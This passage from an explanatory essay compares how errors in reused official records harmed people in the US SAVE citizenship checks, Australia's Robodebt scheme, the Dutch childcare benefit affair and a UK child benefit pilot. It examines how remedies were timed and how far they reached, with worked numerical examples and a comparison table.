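According to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the suspension lasts until the appeal is over and the Court has dealt with any request to hear the case, and it doesn't settle whether the new SAVE is lawful. By late November the docket showed no further step. A final victory for the challengers would stop the government from using the combined data, but it wouldn't update any Social Security records, so the next agency to consult those records could make the same mistakes. In December the Bipartisan Policy Center proposed that Congress instead adapt another Social Security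 database, which states already use to verify new voters, and clearly authorize its use for checking citizenship.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department pays unemployment and student benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, in a scheme known as Robodebt, the department compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported with the tax office's records of what employers had paid them over a year. If the figures didn't match, it asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the department could spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and demand repayment of any benefits that the averaged income seemed to rule out.

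Suppose a casual worker has the same employer all year. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then gets no shifts for the other 13 and claims benefits. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the calculation reduces her entitlement by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. The department therefore demands A$5,850 that she does not owe.

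The tax office's figure is correct and belongs to her, so this is an error of fit, and correcting the tax record would not help her. Before Robodebt, department staff had often obtained the fortnightly figures from employers. Robodebt left this to the recipients, some of whom had to account for work they had done five years earlier.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the benefits legislation. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose job was to investigate complaints. When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed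 debts of at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

People who appealed could win on the main legal point. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income didn't prove a debt and that the department had to prove that the debt existed. He ruled the same way in several other cases that year. The department accepted the rulings for the people concerned but kept averaging other people's income. In terms of the appeal formula, each ruling corrected one mistake but didn't change the rate of new ones.

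The department could do this because a ruling by the tribunal's lower tier applied only to the case in front of it and wasn't published. The department didn't appeal. An appeal would have gone to the upper tier, which did publish its decisions, so other recipients' lawyers could have read them. The Commission recommended publishing lower-tier social security rulings that raise important points of law, a small reform that addresses this failure directly.

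The scheme ended only after people took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that an averaged income could not establish her debt. It had stopped relying on averaging alone about a week earlier. From 2020 it refunded people who had paid, including those who had never complained. The Commission heard from the mothers of two men who had killed themselves before the refunds began, after the department pursued them for debts.

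### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority pays part of many families' childcare costs, and parents have to pay the rest. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. For years it held that a parent who couldn't show that she had paid her full share was entitled to none of that year's benefit.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000, of which the state pays €9,000 and she should pay €1,000. She can prove that she paid only €800. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she must return the full €9,000. If the tax authority had instead paid 90 per cent of the €9,800 she could account for, she would have had to return €180. The finding that €200 is missing may be accurate, but the damage comes from the rule, which makes her repay the whole €9,000 because of it.

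The tax authority both issued and used the findings here, so this case is less typical of borrowed findings than the other three. But findings did pass between its departments. If officials labelled a parent's debt as the result of intent or gross negligence, debt collection staff refused the usual payment plan, and the label could also exclude the family from debt relief. In other cases, officials stopped parents' benefits solely because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used.

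A Dutch parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, the administrative courts and parliament itself, which had passed such strict legislation. The government resigned a month later. As in Australia, an in-house lawyer had warned of the problem. Sandra Palmen advised in 2017 that the tax authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

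Parents could take their cases to independent judges, and many did. For most of the 2010s they lost, because the highest court for these disputes, a division of the Council of State, held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment. In October 2019 the same court decided that it did. Parliament hadn't changed the relevant provision, so the more lenient reading had apparently been available all along.

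The Council of State published a review of its own role in 2021, under a title that means "Lessons from the childcare benefit cases". It concluded that its judges had kept to the strict interpretation for too long, and the head of the division apologised to the parents. Courts rarely publish such reviews, and this one is good evidence that the failure wasn't just a lack of access to reasons and appeals. A mother could receive reasons, file an appeal, present her receipts to an impartial judge and still lose €9,000 over a missing €200. The rulings also gave the tax authority a credible defence against its critics, because the country's highest administrative court had agreed with it.

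The change of interpretation helped parents in later cases but didn't by itself repay those who had already lost. At the end of 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Parents generally had to register before anyone assessed their case, and tens of thousands did. The individual assessments took years.

### When each remedy came and whom it reached

| | Child benefit | SAVE | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
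|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | A flight doesn't show that a family has moved | Citizenship status was out of date | Yearly income doesn't show fortnightly income | A small gap cancelled the whole benefit |
| Did the remedy come before the harm? | For some people in the pilot, and for those who answer in time since March 2026 | In some counties | No | No |
| Did it reach the source? | Yes, HMRC changed the matching and the checks | Partly, as the government added passport data | Only in 2019, when averaging stopped | Only in 2019, when the court changed its interpretation |
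| Did it reach people who didn't complain? | Yes, if payroll records cleared them | Yes in Missouri's revised lists, and where officials checked other records | Yes, through refunds from 2020 | Mostly only if they registered |

The source of an error can be a record or the way an agency uses it. SAVE's mistakes begin with an outdated entry that someone could update, but in the typical Robodebt case the department could only have fixed the problem by no longer treating the yearly income total as proof.

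Individual appeals did little to end any of the four problems on a large scale. HMRC restored thousands of payments at once by checking payroll records, and Missouri took hundreds of voters off its lists after new federal data and a review. Robodebt stopped when the government faced a ruling it couldn't confine to one person. These remedies applied to the whole list, so they also reached people who had stayed silent.

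Governments already had much of the information they needed, or could get it. HMRC runs the payroll tax system, Texas had copies of voters' passports in its licensing files, and the Australian department had the power to ask employers for payslips. In each case officials asked the affected person first, which saved staff time but moved the work to people who were often less able to do it. These four systems could take away something people already had, unlike direct certification for school meals, where a match can only help the child.

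Timing mattered more for some people than for others. A family with savings might hardly notice five weeks without child benefit, while one without savings might miss a rent payment. A voter whose county restores her in January hasn't missed a vote if there was no election in between, but someone wrongly barred on election day can't cast that vote later.

### What failures can and can't teach

These four cases can't show how often the reuse of official findings goes wrong, because all four systems were investigated after something had gone wrong. The National Audit Office opens investigations when people raise concerns, and parliaments set up inquiries into benefits when families haven't received them correctly or on time. Suppose a country has 100 systems that reuse official findings, and 10 of them fail badly. If investigators examine eight of the failures and two of the other 90 systems,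 80 per cent of the systems they investigate are failures, compared with 10 per cent of all the systems.

The investigations are also weak evidence about which safeguard would have worked. HMRC's pilot and rollout come closest to an experiment, but HMRC changed the payroll check, the letter and the travel period at once, then relaxed the standard of proof halfway through. Inquiries also have the benefit of hindsight. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt looks decisive now, but a large department receives a lot of cautious advice, and nobody has counted how often similar warnings were wrong.

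A single case can still refute a general claim. The Dutch rulings show that an independent court does not always stop an unfair use of a finding, and the events after March 2017 show that a winning argument may not spread from one appeal to the next. The HMRC pilot is useful in another way, because it began with a random sample. Out of 200,000 claimants, the match and the checks led HMRC to stop the payments of 1,411 families who were entitled to them, or about 7 in every 1,000. Few agencies that reuse findings have published a comparable figure, and HMRC has one only because the law on data sharing required it to run a pilot first.
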